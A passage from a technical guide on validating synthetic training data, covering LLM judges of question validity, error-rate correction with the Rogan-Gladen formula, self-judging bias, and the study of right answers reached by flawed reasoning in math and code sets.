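| Wording | Is the text free of errors that get in the way of reading it? | "Adult cost tickets 8 and child euros 5." |
| Single conditions | Does each condition make sense alone? | The school sells 120.5 tickets. |
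| Consistency | Can all the conditions hold together? | The school takes 1,000 euros, though even 120 adult tickets would bring in only 960. |
| Completeness | Do the conditions suffice to reach the goal? | Leave out the takings. |

The original question passes every check. Forty adult tickets and 80 child tickets make 120, and they bring in 320 + 400 = 720 euros. The rule for acceptance is a logical "and":

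valid = instruction ∧ wording ∧ single conditions ∧ consistency ∧ completeness

A model's reply to a prompt decides each check, even though the notation looks like formal logic. If the takings were 721 euros instead of 720, the school would have sold 40⅓ adult tickets, which is impossible. Nothing in the text looks wrong, so the model has to do the algebra to find the contradiction. For a question like this, checking consistency is about as hard as solving the problem.

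False alarms can also accumulate when a question must pass every check. If each of five checks independently rejected 5% of valid questions, only 77% (0.95⁵) of valid questions would pass all five.

### How much the checks gain

Shen and colleagues used ValiMath, which has 1,299 valid and 848 invalid questions, to compare the five checks with a single direct question to the judge. The table gives the results for ten of their judges, with arrows running from the single question to the five checks. The shares of questions accepted are calculated from the published precision and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall in one number).

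| Judge | Accuracy | Valid questions accepted | Invalid questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.2% → 78.2% | 78% → 80% | 44% → 24% |
| o4-mini | 73.3% → 79.2% | 76% → 86% | 31% → 31% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% → 72.3% | 70% → 79% | 39% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% → 74.8% | 69% → 69% | 30% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% → 76.0% | 73% → 73% | 31% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.3% → 72.4% | 90% → 96% | 61% → 64% |
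| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.8% → 67.3% | 83% → 84% | 58% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.5% → 67.9% | 85% → 92% | 60% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 68.3% → 68.4% | 86% → 89% | 59% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.1% → 60.2% | 76% → 69% | 54% → 54% |

Direct judging is only modestly better than accepting everything, which would score 60.5%. The checks add between 4 and 9 points for the five models at the top of the table, but the kind of error they reduce varies by model. With DeepSeek-R1, they nearly halve the number of invalid questions accepted, without rejecting any more valid ones. With o4-mini, just as many invalid questions get through as before, and the whole gain comes from rejecting fewer valid ones. The DeepSeek-R1 result is better for someone who wants a clean training set, though someone short of data might prefer the o4-mini result.

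For three models, the gain is under half a point, which could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B accepts more invalid questions with the checks than without. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, gets worse, mainly because its replies without a usable verdict rise from 377 to 615.

F1 can make these gains look larger than they are. Shen and colleagues report their biggest improvement, about 25 points of F1, for Llama-3.1-8B on another test set, but the model's accuracy there rose by 6 points. On ValiMath, accepting every question gives an F1 of 75%, which is higher than DeepSeek-R1 achieves by direct judging.

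Shen and colleagues also removed one check at a time, with o4-mini as the judge. Judging by their scores, removing the wording check lets through about 120 more invalid questions, close to the 119 badly worded questions in ValiMath. Removing the consistency check lets through only about 40 more, although the set has 300 contradictions. This is not a detection rate, because the other checks may catch some contradictions too. The completeness check stops about 33 invalid questions that the others miss, but it also rejects about 37 valid ones. So the checks help more with faults that a careful reader would see at once than with those that make a question unanswerable.

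### What judges miss, and how newer models do

Liang and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on MathDebugger, where half the questions are faulty, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 54% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 76% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Changing the prompt changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, and adding three worked examples made GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B slightly worse.

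In one failure, o1 accepted a geometry question that said an angle was either 30° or 45°, even though the question's other conditions fixed the angle at a single value. o1 treated the two values as alternatives and found that each step made sense locally, but it never checked all the conditions together.

Liang and colleagues also report that models trained for long reasoning often judged worse than general ones. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which scored 68% on the easier questions and 69% on the harder ones, against 72% and 74% for the general model of the same size. QwQ-32B scored only 58% and 56%, but 38% of its replies to the easier questions contained no readable verdict, which probably explains part of the gap. But DeepSeek-R1 was about level with Qwen2.5-72B, and o1 and o4-mini both beat GPT-4o. On ValiMath, the four best results with the five checks all came from reasoning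 models. Specialisation in mathematics and trouble with the required format seem to harm judging more than reasoning itself does.

Liang and colleagues' conclusion that wrong answers are easier to detect than faulty questions is doubtful. Accuracy looks better for answers, but most of the answers were right. On the easier answers, a judge that accepted everything would score 80%, while the best model scored 82% and o3 scored 72%. In a set of repeated runs, F1 for spotting errors was 43% for answers and 68% for questions. The judges were more useful on the harder answers, where accepting everything would score 63% and the best model scored 79%.

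These models are old, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three models from late 2025 on problems with and without a solution. Gemini 3 flagged at least 90% of the impossible problems in every type of puzzle, such as mazes with no way out, but only 21% of 47 impossible questions derived from AIME, the school mathematics competition. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 (at low reasoning effort) each flagged just over 40% of those questions. Yet Gemini 3 was the best of the three at solving the sound AIME questions, with 95% correct, so the model that solved the most questions was not the best at noticing impossible ones. The impossible AIME questions were designed to be hard to spot. A model had planted contradictions inside valid solutions, and Peng and colleagues kept some that a judge recognised only after being told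 where to look.

Several models tested in 2026 rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems, each of which had a single faulty value or assumption. But the two 2026 models that judged research-level solutions for *ResearchMath-14K* differed by almost 19 points, so at least one was far off. A recent model is probably a good judge of short problems with one plain fault. For contest questions and harder ones, it needs its own test on a few hundred labelled examples, and older models' scores on ValiMath or MathDebugger can't replace that test.

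### When a strong solver fails

Wu and colleagues filtered their synthetic programming tasks by having GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, try each one. They dropped every task on which its program passed none of the tests, which removed about 36.9% of them. They reasoned that if such a capable model fails completely, the task is probably ambiguous or underspecified.

This reasoning has some merit. If a task is merely hard, a program for it will often be too slow for the large tests or wrong on rare cases, but still pass a few easy tests. Passing none suggests a misunderstanding about what the task requires. Requiring a perfect score would have been much harsher, and which tasks remained would have depended heavily on the solver. On the tasks that did remain, GPT-5 passed every test 67% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 24% of the time. Both models faced the same tasks and tests, so faults in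 those can't account for the difference.

Still, a zero can have other causes. Wu and colleagues mention errors in the expected outputs. If the vote that produced them was wrong, a correct program fails. The task may also be sound but too hard. These tasks were meant to be difficult, and a rough classifier rated 90% of a sample at 2400 to 2600 on the scale of Codeforces, a competition site, which is well into the range for experts. A solver's failure doesn't show whether a question is sound but hard or simple but unsolvable, so Peng and colleagues treat difficulty and solvability as separate properties.

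The filter also lets faulty tasks through. In the audit of 150 tasks from the fine-tuning set, 10% were not well defined, even though GPT-5 had passed at least one test on each. A solver can pass an ambiguous task by guessing the same interpretation as the models that voted on the outputs. The audit also found expected outputs that were wrongly blank, and a solver might pass those tests with a program that only defines a function and so prints nothing.

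Nobody audited the discarded 36.9%, so the number of sound tasks among them is unknown. Checking 100 of them by hand would show whether the rule removes faulty tasks or just the hardest ones. Discarding the hardest tasks would be a loss, because models may learn the most from them.

### Why a model is a poor judge of its own output

The generator is the most convenient judge, but usually the wrong choice. Lu and colleagues measured a judge's usefulness by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right. If a judge accepts 54 of these and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, 54 of the 70 accepted answers are correct, or 77%, so the gain is 17 points. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero, even though its verdicts would be 90% accurate for a solver that is right 90% of the time.

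They computed this for 21 models that had been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family (such as a larger Llama 3 model) and answers from other families. The gain was smallest for a model's own answers and largest for answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate judges overall. However, they were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers written by themselves or by other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

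The obvious explanation is that the solver and the judge make the same mistakes. If a model misreads "three times more than" while solving a problem, it will probably misread it again while checking and accept its own wrong answer. Lu and colleagues tested a version of this idea by measuring how similar the solver's and the judge's solutions were. Judges accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more alike, even when the two models came from different model families. It therefore matters that the judge approaches problems differently from the solver, and choosing a model from another family doesn't guarantee this.

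Part of the result may have a less damning explanation. Recent reasoning models check their work as they go, so a further check by the same model finds little more. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Both explanations are reasons to spend the money on a different judge.

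An earlier study, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models could pick the best of their own answers. Each model answered a question several times and then chose one of its answers. In 54 of 56 experiments, the chosen answers were not significantly better than a random pick. On school word problems, for instance, Llama 3 70B scored 78.8% by choosing and 77.7% by picking at random. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 2 7B scored only 20% by choosing, against 37% at random.

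The count of 54 is less conclusive than it sounds, because a real difference can fail to reach significance. Llama 3 70B, for example, improved slightly on all four of the study's tasks, but none of the improvements was significant. The models are also several generations old. The study supports the modest claim that models gained little by choosing among their own answers, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this is still largely true of newer models.

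Wu and colleagues provide one figure for the benefit of adding a second model family when solvers vote on the expected outputs of programming tests. Four solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right output 89.9% of the time, while two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3-235B gave it 92.6% of the time. The error rate therefore fell by about a quarter with the same number of solutions.

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues had models judge whether questions were valid, but the same weakness probably applies to that task. If a model writes a question about how many students scored 95% but gives only the average score, it may well fail to detect the missing information when it judges the question.

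### Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors

A judge rejects some valid questions and accepts some invalid ones, so its pass rate can differ from the true share of valid questions. If both error rates have been measured, simple algebra can correct the pass rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and it is a standard way to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

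The judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of valid questions that it accepts. Its specificity, *c*, is the share of invalid questions that it rejects. If a share *v* of the set is valid, the expected pass rate *p* is made up of valid questions rightly accepted and invalid ones wrongly accepted:

*p* = *s* × *v* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *v*)

Solving for *v* gives the formula, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows in a few lines:

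*v* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

With the five checks, DeepSeek-R1 passed 895 of ValiMath's 1,299 valid questions and 137 of its 848 invalid ones. Its sensitivity is 895/1,299, or 0.689, and its specificity is 711/848, or 0.838. If it passes 60% of a new set, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.838 − 1) / (0.689 + 0.838 − 1) = 0.438/0.527, so about 83% of its questions are valid.

The correction lowers the estimated error rate from 40%, the share of questions the judge rejects, to 17%. In a set of 1,000 questions, about 831 would be valid. The judge would pass 573 of these along with 27 invalid ones, and 258 of the 400 questions it rejected would be valid.

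The raw pass rate can also err in the other direction. Lee and colleagues show that it is too high when the true share of valid items is below (1 − *c*) / (2 − *s* − *c*), and too low above that point. For DeepSeek-R1 that point is 34%, so this judge makes a set look better than it is if less than 34% of the items are valid, and worse if more are.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because *s* and *c* are estimates too. If the judge has read *n* questions, and people have labelled *m*₁ valid and *m*₀ invalid ones to measure *s* and *c*, the standard error of *v* is approximately:

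√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *v*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *v*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ ) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

In the example, with 1,000 new questions and all of ValiMath for calibration, the 95% interval is 83% plus or minus 7 points. With only 100 valid and 100 invalid calibration questions, it would be plus or minus 16 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from *s*, so the best way to reduce it here is to label more valid questions. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten labelled examples of each kind to find out where further labels would help most.

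Labelling 200 random questions from the new set by hand, without a judge, would give an interval of about 5 points each way. With a judge this weak, the correction is worthwhile only if labelled data already exist or the same calibration can be used for many sets.

The formula works only with a judge clearly better than chance. Its denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is called Youden's J and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. An error in the estimated *s* or *c* is multiplied by up to 1/J, which is about 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1 but 10 for a judge with a J of 0.1.

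*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case where the correction fails. A judge that monitored agents for customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and on one set it reported none. When such a judge reports no defects, the true rate could be almost anything. If it had reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate might have been anywhere from 29% to 56%, by the paper's rough calculation.

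### Checking that the judge errs alike on the new set

The formula assumes that the judge's *s* and *c* are the same on the new set as on the set used to measure them. Lee and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the correction stays unbiased even if the share of valid questions differs between the two sets.

There are good reasons to doubt this for the example above. A model preselected ValiMath's questions to include more faulty ones, and the faults it could spot may also be easier for other judges to spot. The new set may be simpler or come from a generator that resembles the judge. If the judge's true sensitivity on the new set were 0.75 instead of 0.689, the valid share would be 75%, not 83%.

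*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that such differences can be much larger. Two judges marked the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to mathematics and biology questions. In mathematics, each judge did about equally well on both models' answers. In biology, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on Qwen's answers and only 0.18 on Gemma 3's.

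The other judge, Mistral Large, showed the same pattern, with 0.38 and 0.09. It belongs to neither family, so favouritism towards a related model is an unlikely explanation. Something about Gemma 3's biology answers made them hard for both judges to assess. When Fiedler used one calibration for both models in biology, a corrected comparison rated the wrong model as better with high confidence.

Many users of the formula can only state the assumption that error rates are constant and hope that it holds. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide which points in different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On hand-labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J was high, at 0.84. The study then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, and it lists the assumption among its limitations.

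With DeepSeek-R1's rates, the expected pass rate ranges from 16%, if every question is invalid, to 69%, if every question is valid. A pass rate of 75% on a large new set would imply that 112% of its questions are valid, which is impossible, so the rates don't carry over to that set.

A pass rate within those limits can still mislead, but a small sample from the new set can test it. In the example, an auditor could draw 50 accepted and 50 rejected questions at random and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the ValiMath rates hold, about 48 of the accepted questions and 32 of the rejected ones should be valid. The second number could easily fall anywhere from 26 to 39 by chance. If only 15 of the rejected questions are valid, the judge is behaving differently on this set, and the auditor should discard the 83% figure.

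The same 100 labels also give an estimate that doesn't need the assumption. The judge passed 60% of the set and rejected 40%, so the valid share is 0.6 × 48/50 + 0.4 × 32/50, or 83%, with an interval of about 6 points each way. This is slightly more precise than an estimate from 100 labels in a plain random sample, and much more precise than the correction formula with 200 labels. PPI++, which Fiedler found more reliable than the formula when judges were weak, also uses labels from the set being measured. It starts from the share of valid questions in a hand-checked sample, and adjusts it if the judge's pass rate in that sample differs from its pass rate in the whole set. The adjustment is smaller for worse judges, so a useless judge does little harm to the estimate.

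## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

When a judge or a vote approves a final answer, the steps before it may still be wrong. For example, suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. A model asked how many are left might write "4 × 12 = 58, and 58 − 15 = 33". The first result is ten too high, because 4 × 12 is 48, and the second is ten too low, because 58 − 15 is 43. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 33 is correct.

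### How a wrong chain reaches a right answer

Some errors leave the final answer correct without a second error to cancel them. If a question asks only for the absolute value of *x*, a model that finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 still gives the right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They studied right answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, and sorted 131 flaws in its reasoning into six types.

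Fifteen were errors that did not affect the answer, and 22 were numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64. In 73 cases, the model left out a necessary justification. For example, it divided by *x* without ruling out zero, inferred a general rule from three cases, or assumed without proof that a triangle was equilateral. Whether these omissions count as errors depends on how much proof the question calls for.

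The other 21 were "miracle steps", in which the right result appears without a derivation after confused or failed working. Mang and colleagues tested whether the model already had the answer by making it respond without any working and collecting its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the right one for 83% of the problems with a miracle step and 63% of those with other flaws. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model therefore had some access to answers without reasoning. It may have memorised them, but it could also have made informed guesses in 64 attempts, and 21 cases is a small sample.

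Guessing often produces right answers when there are few options. Suppose a model can work out 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. About 20 guesses will be right, so a quarter of its 80 right answers will be lucky. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare in competition mathematics, but that models that had to pick the better of two replies often picked correctly and gave a flawed critique. The study measured critiques by their similarity to human ones, so some of the "flawed" critiques may have been sound.

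### Chains written from a known answer

A model can also start from an answer in its prompt and write a chain of reasoning that leads to it. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) deliberately used such chains in training. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, attempt questions with known answers, kept the chains that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. After several rounds, the model stopped solving new questions, because it never trained on the ones it got wrong. For those, they marked the right answer in the prompt and asked for a chain that led to it, which they called rationalisation. They then removed the hint from the stored example, so that the model appeared to have found the answer unaided.

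One of their prompts includes the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The reasoning in the sample chain is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. This mostly restates the question and does little to explain the answer.

Zelikman and colleagues kept a rationalised chain if it ended in the right answer. A right answer is some evidence of sound reasoning when the model has to find it among five options, but very little when the model can copy it from the prompt. They also acknowledged that tasks where a lucky guess is likely, such as yes-or-no questions, produce many poor chains.

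A later paper, *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), shows how such chains can go wrong. Models were given a student's wrong answer and had to write reasoning that led to it. They often solved the problem correctly, then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer. One chain derived the right answer, 18, then changed the calculation to get 36. Another found 10, then subtracted 6 for no reason to get 4.

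This was a harder test than STaR's because no sound chain leads to a wrong answer, and it doesn't measure how often rationalisation fails when the hint is right. It does match the case where the hint is a wrong pseudo-label. A model that can't solve a question might also use an unsound step to reach a correct hint. It is therefore worth recording with each stored chain whether the generator had seen the answer.

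### Labelling the first wrong step

The most direct way to measure the quality of a chain of reasoning is to have experts read it and mark the first wrong step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *ProcessBench* for 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. They asked only for the first error because the steps after it are hard to classify. If a step gives *x* = 2 when *x* should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still use the wrong value.

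The work is difficult even for people with doctoral-level training in mathematics. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. Their rates therefore cover only solutions on which experts could agree, which may be the clearer ones.

Experts agree more often on whether a chain contains an error than on where the error is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two models. The labels agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but when both named a faulty step, they named the same one only 51% of the time.

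A first-error label also misses everything after the first error, and it doesn't show whether the error matters. A slip in an approach that the model soon abandons gets the same label as a false step that the whole answer depends on.

### Checking each step against what came before

Another method is to check whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a checker that splits a solution into steps and uses a model to judge each one separately. The solution passes only if every step does. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the method raised F1 for spotting flawed solutions from 76% to 83%.

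This checker doesn't test for calculation errors, which other tools handle, so it could pass a chain with a wrong sum. False alarms add up across steps, as they do across the five checks on a question. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps will reject about a third of sound chains with 20 independent steps.

A chain can also pass every check even though the question is invalid. *Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats a flawless solution as a sign that a newly written problem is solvable, and discards the problem if its solution has a logical flaw. This filter is sensible, but it can miss contradictions. For example, if a question gives a rectangle sides of 6 m and 4 m and a perimeter of 30 m, then "the area is 6 × 4 = 24 m²" follows from the sides. The chain never uses the perimeter, so checking its steps doesn't expose the conflict.

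The judge may also fail to check the steps closely. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answer alone. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, against 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. A wrong number that later steps don't use resembles a typing error, so accepting it could be reasonable. The judges also accepted almost as many solutions when the last quarter of the reasoning was deleted, which is harder to justify.

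Showing a judge the reference answer may not help it catch flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judges the correct answer along with the solution. The judges caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed chains that ended in a wrong answer. For flawed chains that ended in the right answer, the catch rate fell by 8 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

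Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the judges that the wrong answer a solution reached was known to be correct. The share of these flawed chains that the judges flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when they saw no reference answer. Claude Fable 5, the best judge without a reference answer, went from flagging 83% of them to 19%. A pipeline does the same thing when it shows a judge a wrong pseudo-label next to a chain that leads to it. Hiding the stored answer is safer when the judge is checking the reasoning.

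### Running the chain as code

Running a chain written as code rules out the two cancelling errors in the baker's sum. It doesn't rule out a misreading of the question, which can also produce the right answer. Suppose 2 boxes hold 2 pens each, and the program adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them. It still returns the correct total, 4. With 3 boxes of 4 pens, it would return 7 instead of 12. Rerunning a program with different numbers can therefore expose a misreading, if someone has a trusted answer for the new version. Explanations written beside the code need a separate check, since the computer ignores them.

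### Scoring steps with a process reward model

A process reward model is trained to take a question and a partial solution and score the latest step, often with an estimated probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process rewards are harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier for a model to exploit if poorly designed, but outcome rewards don't show which step failed.

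A process reward model learns from labelled steps. PRM800K, a 2023 data set, contains human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, uses automatically generated labels, which cost less. A model writes several continuations from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from that step is 0.75.

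This estimate measures how promising a step is, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. If a step states that 4 × 12 = 58 and the model corrects the error in most continuations, the false step gets a high score. A correct first step in a very hard problem can get a low score because the model can't finish the solution. Scores also rise when the model reaches the right answer by a lucky guess.

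On ProcessBench, open process reward models usually failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and in MATH, a set of competition problems. They did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step and a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a process reward model trained on pseudo-labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this test.

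Liang and colleagues tested how well three process reward models could judge whether synthetic answers were correct. On the easier answers, the models were right 54% to 76% of the time, whereas accepting every answer would have been right 80% of the time. On the harder ones, the best model was right 75% of the time, compared with 63% for accepting everything. But each model scored the whole solution as one step, so the test didn't use the main advantage of scoring steps separately.

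### How often right answers have flawed reasoning

The table collects counts from several studies. Each rate is a share of only the reasoning chains that reached a right answer. The last row comes from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), which counted a chain as flawed if an automatic score fell below 0.8.

| Study | Models | Task | Right answers | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
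| Zheng and colleagues | Twelve open Qwen and Llama models | GSM8K, school word problems | 200 | 3.5% |
| Same | Same | MATH, competition problems | 500 | 18.8% |
| Same | Same | OlympiadBench, olympiad problems | 500 | 32.2% |
| Same | Same | Omni-MATH, olympiad problems | 500 | 51.8% |
| Guo and colleagues, *Right Is Not Enough* | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | OpenMathReasoning, olympiad problems | 52 | 42.3% |
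| Same | Same | Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 | 46.2% |
| Same | Same | International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 | 100% |
| Mang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Questions chosen to provoke flawed reasoning | 29 | 13.8% |
| Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | 27 | 29.6% |
| Same | Claude 4 Sonnet | Same | 26 | 42.3% |
| Same | o4-mini | Same | 25 | 48.0% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physics from *Humanity's Last Exam* | 154 | 15.6% |
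| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | GSM8K | Part of 10,734 chains | 55.4% on average |

ProcessBench gives the clearest evidence on difficulty, because all four of its rates come from similar models and the same rules. The share of flawed chains rose from 3.5% on school problems (GSM8K) to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad problems (Omni-MATH), and every model had a higher share on harder problems. Longer solutions explain only a little of this, since they grew only from about five steps to about eight. If errors occurred independently at each step, the error rate per step would have to rise from about 0.7% to nearly 9% to produce these figures.

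The GSM8K rates of 3.5% and 55.4% can't both describe the same kind of flaw. The first comes from experts looking for a wrong step, and the second comes from an automatic score with a fixed threshold. The models differ too, but that is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold gap. The expert figure is the better guide to actual errors. The finding that flawed reasoning is extremely rare in competition mathematics is open to similar doubt, because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged those solutions. On MATH, experts found flawed reasoning in 18.8% of right answers. The low rate in competition mathematics may reflect better solvers, but Gemini may also have missed flaws.

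The number of solutions judged flawed also depends on the standard of proof. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo and colleagues counted a solution as flawed if it relied on a pattern without proving it. On International Mathematical Olympiad problems, where the proof is usually the hard part, all 13 solutions with right answers were flawed by their standard. The paper's introduction also gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions to OpenMathReasoning problems, but its table gives that figure as the share with sound reasoning.

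Yeadon and colleagues used a narrower test and did not count a plausible claim without a proof as an error. They found errors in 24 of 154 solutions that reached the right answer. Eight were in approaches that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that left the answer unchanged. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions, or 1.3%. In one, the model wrongly treated two values, about 11.79 and 11.85, as equal. The task was to count the values below 14, so the count was still correct.

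The relevant rate is 15.6% for someone who wants every stored step to be true, and 1.3% for someone who only needs a valid route to the answer. These are among the newest models in the table, and the task is hard, so the low figure is encouraging. But the set had only 79 questions, and a faulty step may do less damage in a physics problem than in an olympiad proof.

A right answer is still some evidence of sound reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to look for defects in Nemotron 3 Super's solutions to AIME 2026 problems. The panel found an average of 0.17 fatal defects per solution when the answer was right and 2.31 when it was wrong.

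### Audits that grade reasoning and labels separately

The same gap appears outside mathematics. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built a test from ten people's conversations with an AI companion. For each of 1,533 messages, a model recorded where to find what the person was referring to, such as earlier in the current exchange or in the person's profile, and gave a reason for its answer. Later stages of the pipeline wrote and checked a reference reply to each message.

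A different model then audited the result and flagged 395 written reasons (25.8%) as failing to justify the recorded location. The most common fault was a claim that something was absent when it was in the conversation. Behnam and colleagues read 40 of the flagged reasons by hand and confirmed 34 as faulty, and they found no fault in 50 that the auditor had passed. The true rate is therefore probably a little over 20%. By contrast, only 7 of the 1,533 reference replies (0.5%) failed their check.

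That comparison somewhat favors the replies, because the pipeline had checked them against the conversation and the team repaired many during the audit. Still, about one in five of the written reasons was wrong, and anyone who trained a model on them because the replies were so accurate would be training on those errors.

People also write faulty reasoning for correct answers. Human experts wrote *Humanity's Last Exam*, so it serves as a comparison for model-written sets. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded each question, answer and reference solution separately, and the solutions were valid least often. In mathematics, 65.9% of the solutions were invalid, compared with 36.8% of the answers and fewer than 8% of the questions. In chemistry, 70.3% of the solutions were invalid, although 67.3% of the answers were valid.

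These shares cover only the 1,832 items that did not pass the first stage of checking, so the rates for all 2,500 must be lower if the items that passed had errors less often. Not every invalid solution contains false reasoning. In mathematics, the most common defect was missing information, and in computer science it was notation that obscured or changed the meaning. The exam is graded only on final answers, so its authors may also have taken less care over the solutions.

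### Reporting the two rates

A report should not present an answer-match rate as a reasoning-correctness rate. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 generated chains end in the stored answer, and an expert checks 100 of those 900 at random and finds 80 without a wrong step. The report should give both the 90% match rate and the 80% rate of sound reasoning among the matching chains checked. Together they suggest that about 72% of the full set has both a matching answer and sound reasoning, with a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 78%. The report should also state whether a missing justification counted as an error and whether the generator or the checker had seen the answer.

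This check is still needed when a model has approved the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues studied CoT-Pass@k, which counts a right answer only if a judge also approves the chain. On older models, it averaged 19.7 points lower than the same measure without the judge, but on newer ones only 4.1 points lower. These judges had also accepted chains with planted errors, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning greatly improved. It is worth planting errors in a few dozen sound chains to see how many a judge catches before quoting its approval rate.

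## Writing questions so that fewer are faulty

When a model writes the question first, the question may not have an answer. Several methods instead start from a solution, a known number or a working program, and have the model write a question to fit it. This prevents some faults and makes others easier to catch, but each method leaves something unchecked.

### Drafting the solution first

Shao and colleagues' Synthetic Prompting generates each example in a backward step and a forward step, then selects the best ones as demonstrations.

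In the backward step, the model receives a topic word and a target number of steps. It first writes a reasoning chain of about that length as code, then writes a question to match. The topic word is picked at random from a list of up to 1,000 nouns that the model wrote beforehand, which keeps the subjects varied. The target is at least the length of the shortest seed chain and, for word problems, at most four lines more than the longest. A simple filter drops questions that are duplicates, repeat a five-word phrase or don't mention the topic word.

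Suppose the topic is "garden" and the target is a three-line solution. The model might write *rows* = 6, *plants* = *rows* × 8 and *left* = *plants* − 5, followed by the question "A garden has 6 rows of 8 plants, and frost kills 5 of them. How many are left?" The model has already written every number the solution needs before it starts on the question, so it no longer has to predict which facts will be enough, although it can still leave one out.

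In the forward step, the model sees the finished question without the draft and writes three new chains. If at least two agree on the answer, the pipeline stores the shortest agreeing chain with the question; otherwise, it drops the question. Shao and colleagues store a new chain because they found that chains written for a finished question fit it better than the draft does.

The vote does not include the draft's own answer. Comparing that answer with the majority answer would have been an easy extra test, because if the two differ, the draft, the wording or the new chains contain a mistake.

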